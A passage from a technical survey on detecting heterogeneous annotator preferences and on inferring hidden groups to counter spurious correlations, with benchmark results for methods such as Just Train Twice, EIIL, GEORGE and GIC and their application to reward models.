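Suppose two different people disagree on a pair 40% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 25% of the time. The gap is 0.15, and persistent disagreement is twice that, 0.30. The 40% rate also gives $\mu^2=0.2$, so the more popular response gets about 72% of the labels.

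Even with repeats, the source of the 25% remains unclear. In one population that fits, everyone has a preference but mislabels 14.6% of the time, with 82% of people on one side and 18% on the other. In another, half of the annotators have no preference and flip a coin for every label, while the other half always give the same answer. Both have $\tau=0.30$. If people abstain exactly when they have no preference, letting them abstain would distinguish the two populations, since nobody would abstain in the first and half would in the second. Abstentions alone determine $\mu$ and $\alpha$ but give no information about $\tau$, so Saravanan and colleagues need both repeats and abstentions to determine all three quantities.

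The identity requires the two answers to be independent given the person's type, and applying it to one pair at a time takes many labels. Saravanan and colleagues derive sample sizes sufficient to tell whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie above or below chosen thresholds. For one pair whose values are 0.1 away from the thresholds, their formulas require about 15,000 repeated pairs of labels, 61,000 single labels and 960 labels with an option to abstain for 95% confidence. These bounds are conservative. In their simulations, which used somewhat wider margins, at most 64 repeats and 64 abstention labels per pair were enough alongside 512 single labels. A researcher can also average the gap over many pairs, which gives the average persistent disagreement without measuring any one pair precisely.

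The paper appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop, and its only experiments use synthetic data generated from the constructions in the proofs. These experiments confirm the algebra but don't test how well the assumptions fit people. The value of $\tau$ also doesn't determine how many types there are, since a variance of 0.30 could come from two distinct groups or from a continuous range of opinion.

### Choices among three responses

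Several kinds of richer data can reveal opposing preferences. In the table below, each extra step of length adds two points for half of the annotators and subtracts two for the other half. The table compares this mixed group with annotators who have no preferences.

| What researchers collect | Opposed tastes | No preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One choice per person between a longer and a shorter response | 50% choose the longer | 50% choose the longer |
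| One choice per person among a short, a medium and a long response | 44%, 12%, 44% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Two choices per person, each between a longer and a shorter response | 79% go the same way twice | 50% go the same way twice |
| One choice per person with an option to abstain | Nobody abstains | Everyone abstains |
| Average response time, in the model described below | 76% of the time on the right | 100% |

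The medium response does badly in the second row because it is almost nobody's favourite. Pairwise comparisons never reveal this, because as many people rank the medium response above the short one as below it.

A theorem by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari (2012), which Chidambaram and colleagues restate for preference data, generalizes this. With at least three options per choice, a single choice from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of tastes $f(\beta)$. The curvature of the choice probability helps explain why a third option matters. If an option has probability $p$, the curvature is the second derivative of $p$ with respect to the option's own score, which is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. For two equally good options, $p=\tfrac12$ and the curvature is zero, so a small spread of tastes around zero doesn't change how often people choose each option. For three equally good options,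 $p=\tfrac13$ and the curvature is $2/27$, so the spread does change it.

The theorem has conditions beyond the number of options:

1. Scores are linear in known features, and the remaining noise follows the logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule to several options.
2. Extreme tastes are rare enough for the moments of $f$ to determine it. Formally, $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l}$ must be infinite, where $m_l$ is the average of $\lVert\beta\rVert^l$. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
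3. The features of each response can take every combination of values in some region around zero.
4. Tastes are independent of the prompts and responses that people see.

A dataset in which users write their own prompts probably violates the last condition, as in the earlier example of the medical experts. The first condition is the most restrictive. Chidambaram and colleagues, who also build an algorithm for fitting mixtures, list more general reward functions as an open problem. A single type of annotator who disliked medium-length answers would also produce the table's 44%, 12% and 44%, but requiring the score to be linear in length rules that type out. Also collecting pairwise comparisons would help, because these annotators would choose the short response over the medium one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the mixture.

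*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without using features. In its model, a person's utilities for $n$ responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, and the person picks the response with the highest utility. The correlations between utilities are useful for personalization because they indicate whether people who like one response tend to like another.

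These correlations can't be estimated from pairwise choices. The probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their average utilities divided by the standard deviation of the difference, so each pair supplies one number. Three responses therefore give three numbers, but the model has four unknowns, even after it fixes the constant and scale of the utilities, which don't affect choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any $n\ge 3$, infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances give the same pair probabilities. For example, when all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations are, just as it does when tastes are opposed.

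Best-of-three choices determine the averages and covariances. The proof first obtains the probability of each full ranking of three responses. For instance, the probability of $i\succ j\succ k$ is the probability that $j$ beats $k$ minus the probability that $j$ is the best of the three. The proof then recovers the averages and covariances for each triple and shows that only one overall model is consistent with all the triples.

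The result assumes that utilities are normally distributed and that no response's utility is fully predictable from the others once the overall level is fixed. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it doesn't describe a population with two distinct camps. The fitted covariance could contain signs of such a split, such as strong negative correlations between two sets of responses, but it would not distinguish two camps from a continuous range of opinion.

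Both theorems would let a developer learn how common each taste is in the population, but not which annotator holds it. Since each person chooses only once, the recovered tastes could be lasting values or moods that change by the next day. The data are the same in both cases, so showing that a type persists requires at least two answers from the same person.

### Several labels from each annotator

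With annotator identifiers, two labels per person are enough to show that annotators have opposed tastes. In the table, 79% of annotators choose the same way both times, while indifferent annotators would do so half the time. Identifying a particular person's tastes takes many more labels.

Chidambaram and colleagues give a condition for recovering a single annotator's $\beta$ in the linear model. For each pair, the log odds of the annotator's choice equal $\beta^\top d$, where $d$ is the difference between the two options' feature vectors. These equations have a unique solution for $\beta$ if the vectors $d$ span the feature space. This requires at least as many pairs as features, and realistic reward models have very many features. The equations also use exact probabilities, whereas an annotator who sees a pair once gives only one choice.

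Types reduce the burden because data from people of the same type can be pooled. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) analyses $n$ users of $r$ equally common types who compare random pairs from the same $m$ items. Users of the same type share a Bradley-Terry score for each item. The algorithm first computes each user's net wins for each item, which are the number of times the item won minus the number of times it lost. It then clusters users by their $m$ net wins and fits one Bradley-Terry model to each cluster. Clustering the raw answers works badly because each user has answered only a few of the $m(m-1)/2$ possible questions. Net wins preserve most of the distance between types while reducing the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt m$.

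When there are about as many users as items, each user has to supply roughly $r^2$ comparisons times a power of $\log m$, so doubling the number of types $r$ quadruples the comparisons needed from each user. The constants in the theorem are too large for it to guide practice. With two types, 1,000 users and 1,000 items, it requires about 340,000 of the 499,500 possible comparisons from each user, and it still allows errors of up to 14% in each cluster. Far fewer comparisons are probably enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't give that number.

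The assumptions also make clustering easier. Wu and colleagues draw each type's scores independently of the other types, so two types resemble each other only by chance. Annotators of language models probably agree on most comparisons and differ on a few, which makes their types harder to separate. These annotators also rarely judge the same set of responses, so a net-win count for an individual response would mean little. An analyst would have to count wins for features instead, such as how often a person chose the longer response.

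### Response times

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times instead of identifiers or repeated labels. It models choices with the drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology. Evidence for one option or the other builds up over time, with random fluctuations, at an average rate $v$ equal to the difference in utility. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold, $c$ for the first option or $-c$ for the second. The probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2cv)$, so without the times this is a Bradley-Terry model. The times add information about how strong a preference is, because people with stronger preferences reach a threshold sooner on average. The opposed camps in the table therefore decide faster than indifferent people.

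If $c$ is known, each response time can be given a weight such that the average of choice ($+1$ or $-1$) times weight is an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference. Very fast choices get large weights. Echenique and colleagues also show how to estimate $c$ from the same data, mainly from the shortest response times. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators mildly preferred one response and 40% strongly preferred the other, yet the labels split evenly. The 40% would decide faster, which would show that the second response was better on average. With linear scores, the same approach recovers the average weight vector, even if every annotator is anonymous and labels only one pair. The method is designed to estimate that average and does not sort annotators into types.

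The main proofs assume that all annotators have the same threshold and that preference strength is bounded. A cautious annotator would have a higher threshold and take longer over every choice, which the method could mistake for weak preferences. The basic model also leaves out the time people need to take in the options. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but reading time could be a serious problem for language model comparisons, because a long response takes longer to read whether or not the annotator likes it. Their tests used synthetic data and a dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, which require little reading. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

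## Benchmark experiments with groups hidden from the method

Labels alone can't show which features are spurious, so inferring groups from them requires an assumption about how spurious features behave. A popular assumption is that a neural network learns spurious features before the features that ought to decide the label. Researchers have tested methods based on this idea on images and texts whose groups they know but withhold from training, so they can compare the inferred groups with the real ones.

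Four datasets appear in many of these tests:

- Waterbirds contains the bird photographs described earlier. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature.
- CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. The task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature, because only 6% of the blond people are men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are the spurious feature, because contradictions often contain them.
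- CivilComments contains online comments. The task is to recognize toxic ones, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

### Features that a network learns first

Nam and colleagues tested the assumption on coloured digits. In 99% of the training images, each of the ten digits had its own colour. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4% when the training images had no such bias. When the network instead had to name the colour, and the digit was the misleading cue, accuracy was 99.97%, practically the same as without the bias. The two features were equally correlated in both tasks, but the correlation did harm only when the misleading cue was the easier one to learn. Nam and colleagues call a harmful bias malignant and a harmless one benign.

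Malignant biases also affect the training loss. The loss on bias-aligned examples soon drops to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples first rises and starts to fall only later. With a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. A high loss early in training is therefore a clue that an example is bias-conflicting, but only if the bias is malignant.

Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. If $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, it minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

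$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1$$

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q=0.7$, an example whose correct label the network gives probability 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one given probability 0.1 keeps 20%. Training therefore keeps strengthening whatever easy rule the network found first.

The second network trains on the same examples with the usual loss, but each example has the weight

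$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x)+\text{CE}_D(x)}$$

where $\text{CE}_B$ is the cross-entropy loss of the biased network and $\text{CE}_D$ that of the second, "debiased" one. An example with a loss of 3 in the biased network and 1 in the other gets a weight of 0.75. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, the weight is 0.1.

On the coloured digits, this raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, compared with 71.3% for group DRO, which received the colour labels. On CelebA, Nam and colleagues measured accuracy on the portraits that went against the correlation between hair colour and gender. It rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to the 83.4% that group DRO achieved with gender labels.

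Deliberately biasing the first network was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained it with the usual loss instead, the second network reached only 49.9% accuracy on the coloured digits, no better than ordinary training. A network trained with the usual loss eventually learns some of the digit shapes as well as the colours, so its errors identify the bias-conflicting examples less reliably.

### Upweighting a fixed error set

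Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by stopping the first model early. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, $T$. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong. They form the error set $E$.
3. Train a second model on all the data, counting each example in the error set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

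The second model therefore minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example. If $T$ is too large, the first model may fit every training example and leave the error set empty. If $T$ is too small, the model has learned little of anything, and its errors aren't informative. On Waterbirds, the second model did well when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

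The table shows worst-group accuracy on the four datasets. The researchers used a validation set with group labels to choose the settings for every method, including ordinary training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO, with group labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
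| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, which makes that result less impressive. Learning from Failure had lower worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on all four datasets, including 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.8% on CivilComments. Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

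When Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set from the second model's errors every 10 or 20 epochs instead of keeping it fixed, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. They saw a similar problem with CVaR DRO, an older method that always gives more weight to the examples with the highest current loss. On Waterbirds, it alternated between emphasizing the worst group and emphasizing other groups.

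### What the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues then used the withheld group labels to check the error sets. They defined the worst group as the one on which an ordinary model was least accurate, such as waterbirds on land in Waterbirds or blond men in CelebA. Recall is the share of the worst group that was in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that came from the worst group. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

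| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | Error set's approximate share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% |

The error sets contained most of the worst group but consisted mainly of other examples. On MultiNLI, the error set contained nearly a third of the data, and 2.2% of it belonged to the worst group, compared with 1.0% expected in a random third. Just Train Twice also closed the smallest part of the gap on MultiNLI.

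On Waterbirds, the error set contained about 257 images, of which 49 were waterbirds on land. The shares of the other groups can be calculated from the group sizes and from how over-represented Liu and colleagues report each group to be. About 27% of the error set were landbirds on water, which are also bias-conflicting, but more than half were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the correct answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class, with 23% of the training images. The same calculation for CelebA gives an error set of about 76% blond women and 9% blond men, although blond people are only 15% of the training data. Both error sets thus reflect which label is rare as well as which examples go against the spurious feature. Preference pairs have no rare label once the order of responses is random, so their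 error sets could not help by picking out examples with a rare label.

The error set helps this much despite being imprecise because upweighting it makes the background a much weaker clue to the type of bird. Suppose, for illustration, that the second model's training data includes 50 copies of each of the 257 Waterbirds images in the error set. Waterbirds on land then rise from 1% of the total weight to about 14%, while landbirds on land fall from 73% to about 21%. Among birds with a land background, the share of waterbirds rises from under 2% to about 40%. The other images in the error set reduce this effect but don't cancel it.

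A swap test supports the explanation. Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group, for example one waterbird on land with another. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, falling from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. So the second model benefited from the proportions of the groups in the error set, and it hardly mattered which members of each group the set contained.

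The swap test covers only one dataset. With noisy labels the result could well differ, because a first model's errors would include many mislabelled examples, and a random swap would replace most of them with correctly labelled ones. The test also shows that high worst-group accuracy is weak evidence that a method inferred the groups accurately, because on Waterbirds a set with four out of five examples from outside the worst group was enough for a gain of 14 points.

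### Environments that expose a reference model

A first model's mistakes can also define environments for invariant learning. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) does this with a method called EIIL. The method trains an ordinary model, called the reference model, and freezes it. It then divides the training examples between two environments so that the reference model violates the invariance requirement as much as possible. Finally, it trains a new model that has to do well in both environments.

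The division starts from soft assignments. Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the reference model's loss in that environment is

$$\tilde R^e(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $\tilde\Phi(x_i)$ is the reference model's output and $w$ is a factor that scales it. The measure of violation comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), a standard method of invariant learning. It is the size of the derivative of $\tilde R^e$ with respect to $w$ at $w=1$. If the derivative is zero in every environment, the model's confidence is about right everywhere. If it is far from zero, the model ought to be more confident in one environment and less confident in another. EIIL adjusts the assignments $q_i(e)$ to make the derivatives as large as possible.

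With two classes, we can work out what this division looks like. Code the label as $y=\pm1$ and write $f$ for the reference model's output, which is positive when the model predicts $+1$. With logistic loss, an example contributes

$$-\,y f\,\sigma(-yf)$$

to the derivative. The contribution is negative if the prediction is correct and positive if it is wrong, so correct and incorrect examples cancel each other out when they share an environment. The largest derivatives come from putting all the correctly classified examples in one environment and all the errors in the other. On CivilComments, which was too large for the gradient procedure to be practical, Creager and colleagues used a shortcut that produced exactly this split. The inferred groups are then the same kind as in Just Train Twice, and only the second stage differs.

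If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, one environment contains the bias-aligned examples and the other contains the bias-conflicting ones. This is the kind of split that made a feature look unstable in the earlier two-feature example. Creager and colleagues prove that this split violates the requirement as much as possible, but their proof does not cover reference models that use a mixture of features.

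Inferred environments can be useful in practice even when they mix several groups. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the landbirds on water and most of the waterbirds on land in the same environment. Training with group DRO on the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for true group labels. Partially trained reference models worked better on this dataset, possibly because networks learn simple cues such as background colour early. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for true group labels.

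### Coloured digits with the roles swapped

Lin and colleagues devised a paired test that shows how much these results depend on the choice of dataset. Both versions have two classes and, as in the earlier two-feature example, shape agrees with the label on 75% of the training images and colour on 85%. In the first version shape is valid and colour is spurious, and in the second the roles are swapped. At test time the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

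| Method | Test accuracy when colour is spurious | Test accuracy when shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the valid feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

A model that relied entirely on shape would score about 75% on the first test and 10% on the second. One that relied entirely on colour would score about 10% and 85%. EIIL therefore relied mostly on shape both times, and Learning from Failure relied mostly on colour both times, like ordinary training. As the impossibility theorem implies, neither method could adapt to which feature was valid. EIIL did slightly better than IRM given the true environments on the first version because its built-in assumption happened to be right.

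Learning from Failure did badly on the first version even though it had worked well on Nam and colleagues' own coloured digits. Their labels always matched the digit, whereas a quarter of the labels here contradict the shape. The biased network's errors therefore include many examples whose labels also contradict the shape, which may have made the reweighting less useful.

Better weights would not have solved the problem. Colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the images. If these images counted 5.7 times as much as the rest, colour would agree with the label only half the time, while shape would still agree 75% of the time. This would remove the misleading cue in the first version, but in the second version it would remove the valid feature, colour, and leave the spurious one, shape.

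Creager and colleagues had already seen signs of this in their digit experiments, where shape is the valid feature and colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average. They varied the share of labels they flipped at random. When they flipped more than 20%, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the environments supplied by the dataset. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, shape predicted the labels better than colour did, so ordinary training did well. EIIL failed because its reference model also learned shape, and the inferred environments then made shape look unstable.

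A hand-written reference model that used only colour worked at every noise level, so the failure came from the choice of reference model. But writing such a model requires knowing that colour is spurious. An analyst without that knowledge would have to guess what the reference model relies on, and couldn't tell from its training accuracy.

### Tuning without group labels

The main objection to these methods is that they rely on a validation set with group labels. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with settings that maximized average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracies.

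| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for the worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for the average | CelebA, tuned for the worst group | CelebA, tuned for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

A fair comparison is ordinary training that was also tuned without group labels, for which *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports 63.3% on Waterbirds and 40.3% on CelebA. Just Train Twice therefore lost its advantage without group labels and did about as well as ordinary training.

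This makes sense because upweighting the error set lowers average accuracy, so a search for the best average tends to pick settings that resemble ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found that the search typically chose longer training and weaker regularization (a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small). Both make it easier for the first model to fit the examples that the error set should contain. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, point out that a failure in the first stage also carries over into the second, because the inferred groups are then misleading.

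Just Train Twice needs few validation labels. With 119 labelled images from Waterbirds, it still reached 86.9%, although halving that number lowered the result to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 labelled images were enough for 82.2%. The harder requirement is knowing which groups to label. A developer who suspects a length bias in preference pairs can label it automatically by counting words, but a bias that nobody suspects will not appear in the validation labels.

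Tuning is a concern for invariant learning more broadly. Creager and colleagues cite a large comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor other invariant methods consistently beat ordinary training on new image data with careful model selection. Creager and colleagues reused settings that had worked in earlier studies of IRM and group DRO, and they describe their results as an optimistic view of what these methods can do.

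### Clusters as a substitute for group labels

GEORGE, a method from Sohoni and colleagues, uses no group labels at any stage. It trains an ordinary model and takes the features from the layer before the output. It then clusters the examples within each class by these features, choosing the number of clusters automatically. Finally, it trains a new model with group DRO, treating the clusters as groups. The accuracy on the worst cluster of the validation set determines when training stops.

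Clustering a model's features may reveal hidden groups because the model can't treat two kinds of example differently if their features are the same. If waterbirds on land have a higher error rate than waterbirds on water, the two must differ at least partly in the model's features. Clustering may still miss this difference, since the features may also vary in many other ways.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. When Sohoni and colleagues used the true validation groups to choose the stopping point, it reached 83.8%. Without those group labels, it reached 83.3% when they used a validation set in which the rare groups were more common than in training. This partly answers the objection about tuning, because the clusters were a reasonably good substitute for group labels.

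The results were weaker on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to only 53.7%, compared with 89.3% with true group labels. The best-matching cluster for blond men had a recall of at least 88% and a precision of at least 14%. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a model pretrained on a massive image collection, precision rose to 93%, recall fell to 68%, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But the pretrained features did worse on the other datasets. Choosing features for a new dataset would need some measure of success, and they leave automating this choice to future work.

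Accuracy on the worst cluster also overestimated accuracy on the worst true group. For the ordinary CelebA model, accuracy was 56.7% on the worst cluster and 40.3% on the worst group. After training with GEORGE, the figures were 70.8% and 53.7%. Worst-cluster accuracy correctly indicated that the model had improved, but someone without group labels would have overestimated the improved model's accuracy on blond men by 17 points.

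Clustering was most informative in a medical dataset used to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with and without a patch almost perfectly. In 70% of the runs it also found a cluster of benign lesions without a patch in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The clusters corresponded to a real medical difference that the class labels didn't record. The model's score for ranking malignant above benign lesions was 0.957 overall, where 1 is perfect, but 0.875 on the biopsied group. Retraining on the clusters raised the score on that group only to 0.876. Group DRO with the true groups did no better, so the biopsied cases were probably just hard to classify.

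### Groups from a second dataset

A more recent method, GIC, looks for a feature whose relation to the label changes between two datasets. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, take the training data and a comparison dataset in which the groups occur in somewhat different proportions. They train a classifier to produce a guess $\hat s$ at the spurious feature by minimizing

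$$H(y,\hat s)\;-\;\gamma\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid \hat s)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid \hat s)\big)$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the guess predicts the label well in the training data. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the relation between guess and label differs between the datasets, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. A good guess at the spurious feature should predict the training labels but have a different relation to the labels in the comparison data. Each combination of label and guess then forms a group for the second stage of training.

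A comparison dataset from a different source supplies the kind of outside information that the impossibility theorem requires. The method still assumes that valid features relate to the label in the same way in both datasets. Han and Zou also suggest that developers without a second dataset can create one by resampling the training data according to an ordinary model's errors. This adds no outside information, so the result again depends on which examples the first model gets wrong.

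In Han and Zou's 2024 comparison, GIC reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. Just Train Twice reached 83.8% and 81.5%, EIIL reached 77.2% and 81.7%, and ordinary training reached 62.6% and 47.7%. The two older methods thus still had a large advantage over ordinary training. As in the earlier experiments, all of these results relied on validation data with group labels, which Han and Zou used to decide when to stop training.

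Part of GIC's lead came from its second stage, which trains on blends of examples that share a label but differ in the inferred spurious feature. When both methods used plain upweighting as the second stage, GIC's groups gave 84.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 83.8% for Just Train Twice. GIC's better groups made a larger difference on CelebA, where the scores were 87.2% and 81.5%.

Of the people in CelebA whom GIC placed in the wrong gender group, 91.7% were women classed as men, and these women typically had short hair. The inferred groups seem to reflect hair length and similar visual cues as well as gender. Training on blends worked about as well with GIC's groups (89.4%) as with the true gender labels (89.3%), which suggests that a mismatch with the withheld labels isn't always an error. The researchers named gender as the spurious feature, but the networks may have relied on something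 that only partly coincides with it.

### Training on the group labels that exist

A developer who has to label some groups for validation anyway could also train on those labels. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) train a network in the ordinary way on examples without group labels, then retrain only its last layer, using group DRO on separate examples with group labels. Using separate examples matters because a large network memorizes the rare examples in its training data, and its features distinguish the rare groups more clearly in images it has not seen. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than Just Train Twice on the same four datasets, with only one additional setting to choose.

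Lokhande and colleagues also use partial group labels. Their method keeps the known labels, considers every assignment of the unlabelled examples that gives each group roughly its expected size, and trains against the assignment with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, the true worst-group loss can't exceed the loss that training minimizes. The expected sizes can be estimated from the labelled examples if these are a random sample.

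Both approaches avoid having to guess each example's group correctly, but they work only for groups that someone has already defined.

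## Experiments that reweight preference pairs for reward models

No published work appears to test Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure or environment inference on reward models. Related experiments give some idea of what such a test might find, and simple arithmetic shows why label noise is a bigger problem for preference pairs than for photographs.

Most recent work on biased reward models uses more information than those methods did. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) requires a recorded bias attribute for every pair. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses known domains, and *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats different wordings of the same request as environments. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates its own descriptions of a reward model's biases, but it creates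 bias-conflicting pairs by rewriting rejected responses to include the feature that the model wrongly rewards, rather than looking for such pairs in the existing data.

### More weight for misranked pairs

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a direct test. It used DPO, in which the language model itself acts as the reward model. If the model gives a pair's label probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$ and the pair's influence on training is proportional to $1-p$, so misranked pairs already count for more. Multiplying the loss by $1-p$ to emphasize misranked pairs even more gave worse results than ordinary DPO, while multiplying it by $p^{0.05}$ to emphasize them less gave better results.

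The second change raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 47.5% to 49.8%, and its length-corrected win rate from 48.2% to 54.7%. The two changes differ greatly in strength. The table shows how much influence a pair has under each change, calculated from the loss formulas.

| Probability the model gives to the label | Ordinary DPO | Loss times $1-p$ | Loss times $p^{0.05}$ |
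|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The first change nearly stops the model from learning from pairs it already ranks correctly. The second mainly reduces the influence of the most extreme errors, and misranked pairs still count more than correctly ranked ones.

The result is consistent with many extreme errors being wrong labels, but there are other explanations. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks at the start, so some of these pairs may be too hard for the model. The labels also came from AI judges. Most importantly, the misranked pairs were errors of the model being trained, whereas Just Train Twice uses the errors of a separate model that has ideally learned little except the spurious feature. An average win rate also wouldn't show whether a small group had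 benefited.

### A shortcut model without the pictures

A reward model for answers about images should check each answer against the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found that the text alone is usually enough to predict the label. They trained reward models on three datasets, starting from InternVL2-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They also trained text-only versions on the same pairs with the images removed. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

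| Dataset | How the labels arose | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V compared the answers | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | The rejected answer is a correct one with false details added | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | People corrected errors in a model's answers | 87.0% | 85.5% |

In POVID, the added details were often unrelated to the question, so a model could recognize the rejected answer without the picture. Length explained little of the text-only models' success, since their accuracy dropped only slightly on test sets where the preferred answer was longer half the time.

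These shortcuts did not carry over to other datasets. The models with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset but only 68.1% on the other two, and the one trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, worse than guessing. Li and colleagues then split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model ranked the pair correctly. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. This suggests that it relied on the same shortcuts, although mislabelled or very difficult test pairs would also make both models fail on the same pairs.

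Their remedy is to train the two models side by side and to weight each pair in the main model's training with the formula from Learning from Failure,

$$w=\frac{L_t}{L+L_t}$$

where $L_t$ is the text-only model's loss on the pair and $L$ is the main model's loss. Pairs that only the text-only model gets wrong therefore count most. After training, the text-only model is no longer necessary.

To get a biased first model, Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure relied on the network learning the spurious feature first, whereas removing the images ensures that the first model can only use the text.

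Average accuracy across datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within datasets fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained less across datasets, at 6.4 and 6.8 points. The reweighted models were also better at choosing the best of 64 answers. On the MM-Vet benchmark, answers chosen by the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V scored 39.9, lower than the 43.4 scored without any selection. Answers chosen by the reweighted model scored 44.5.

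The weight formula has no setting to tune, and Li and colleagues kept the other settings the same in all their experiments. The method therefore largely does without a validation set with group labels. Just Train Twice needed one, and its reliance on such a set was its main weakness.

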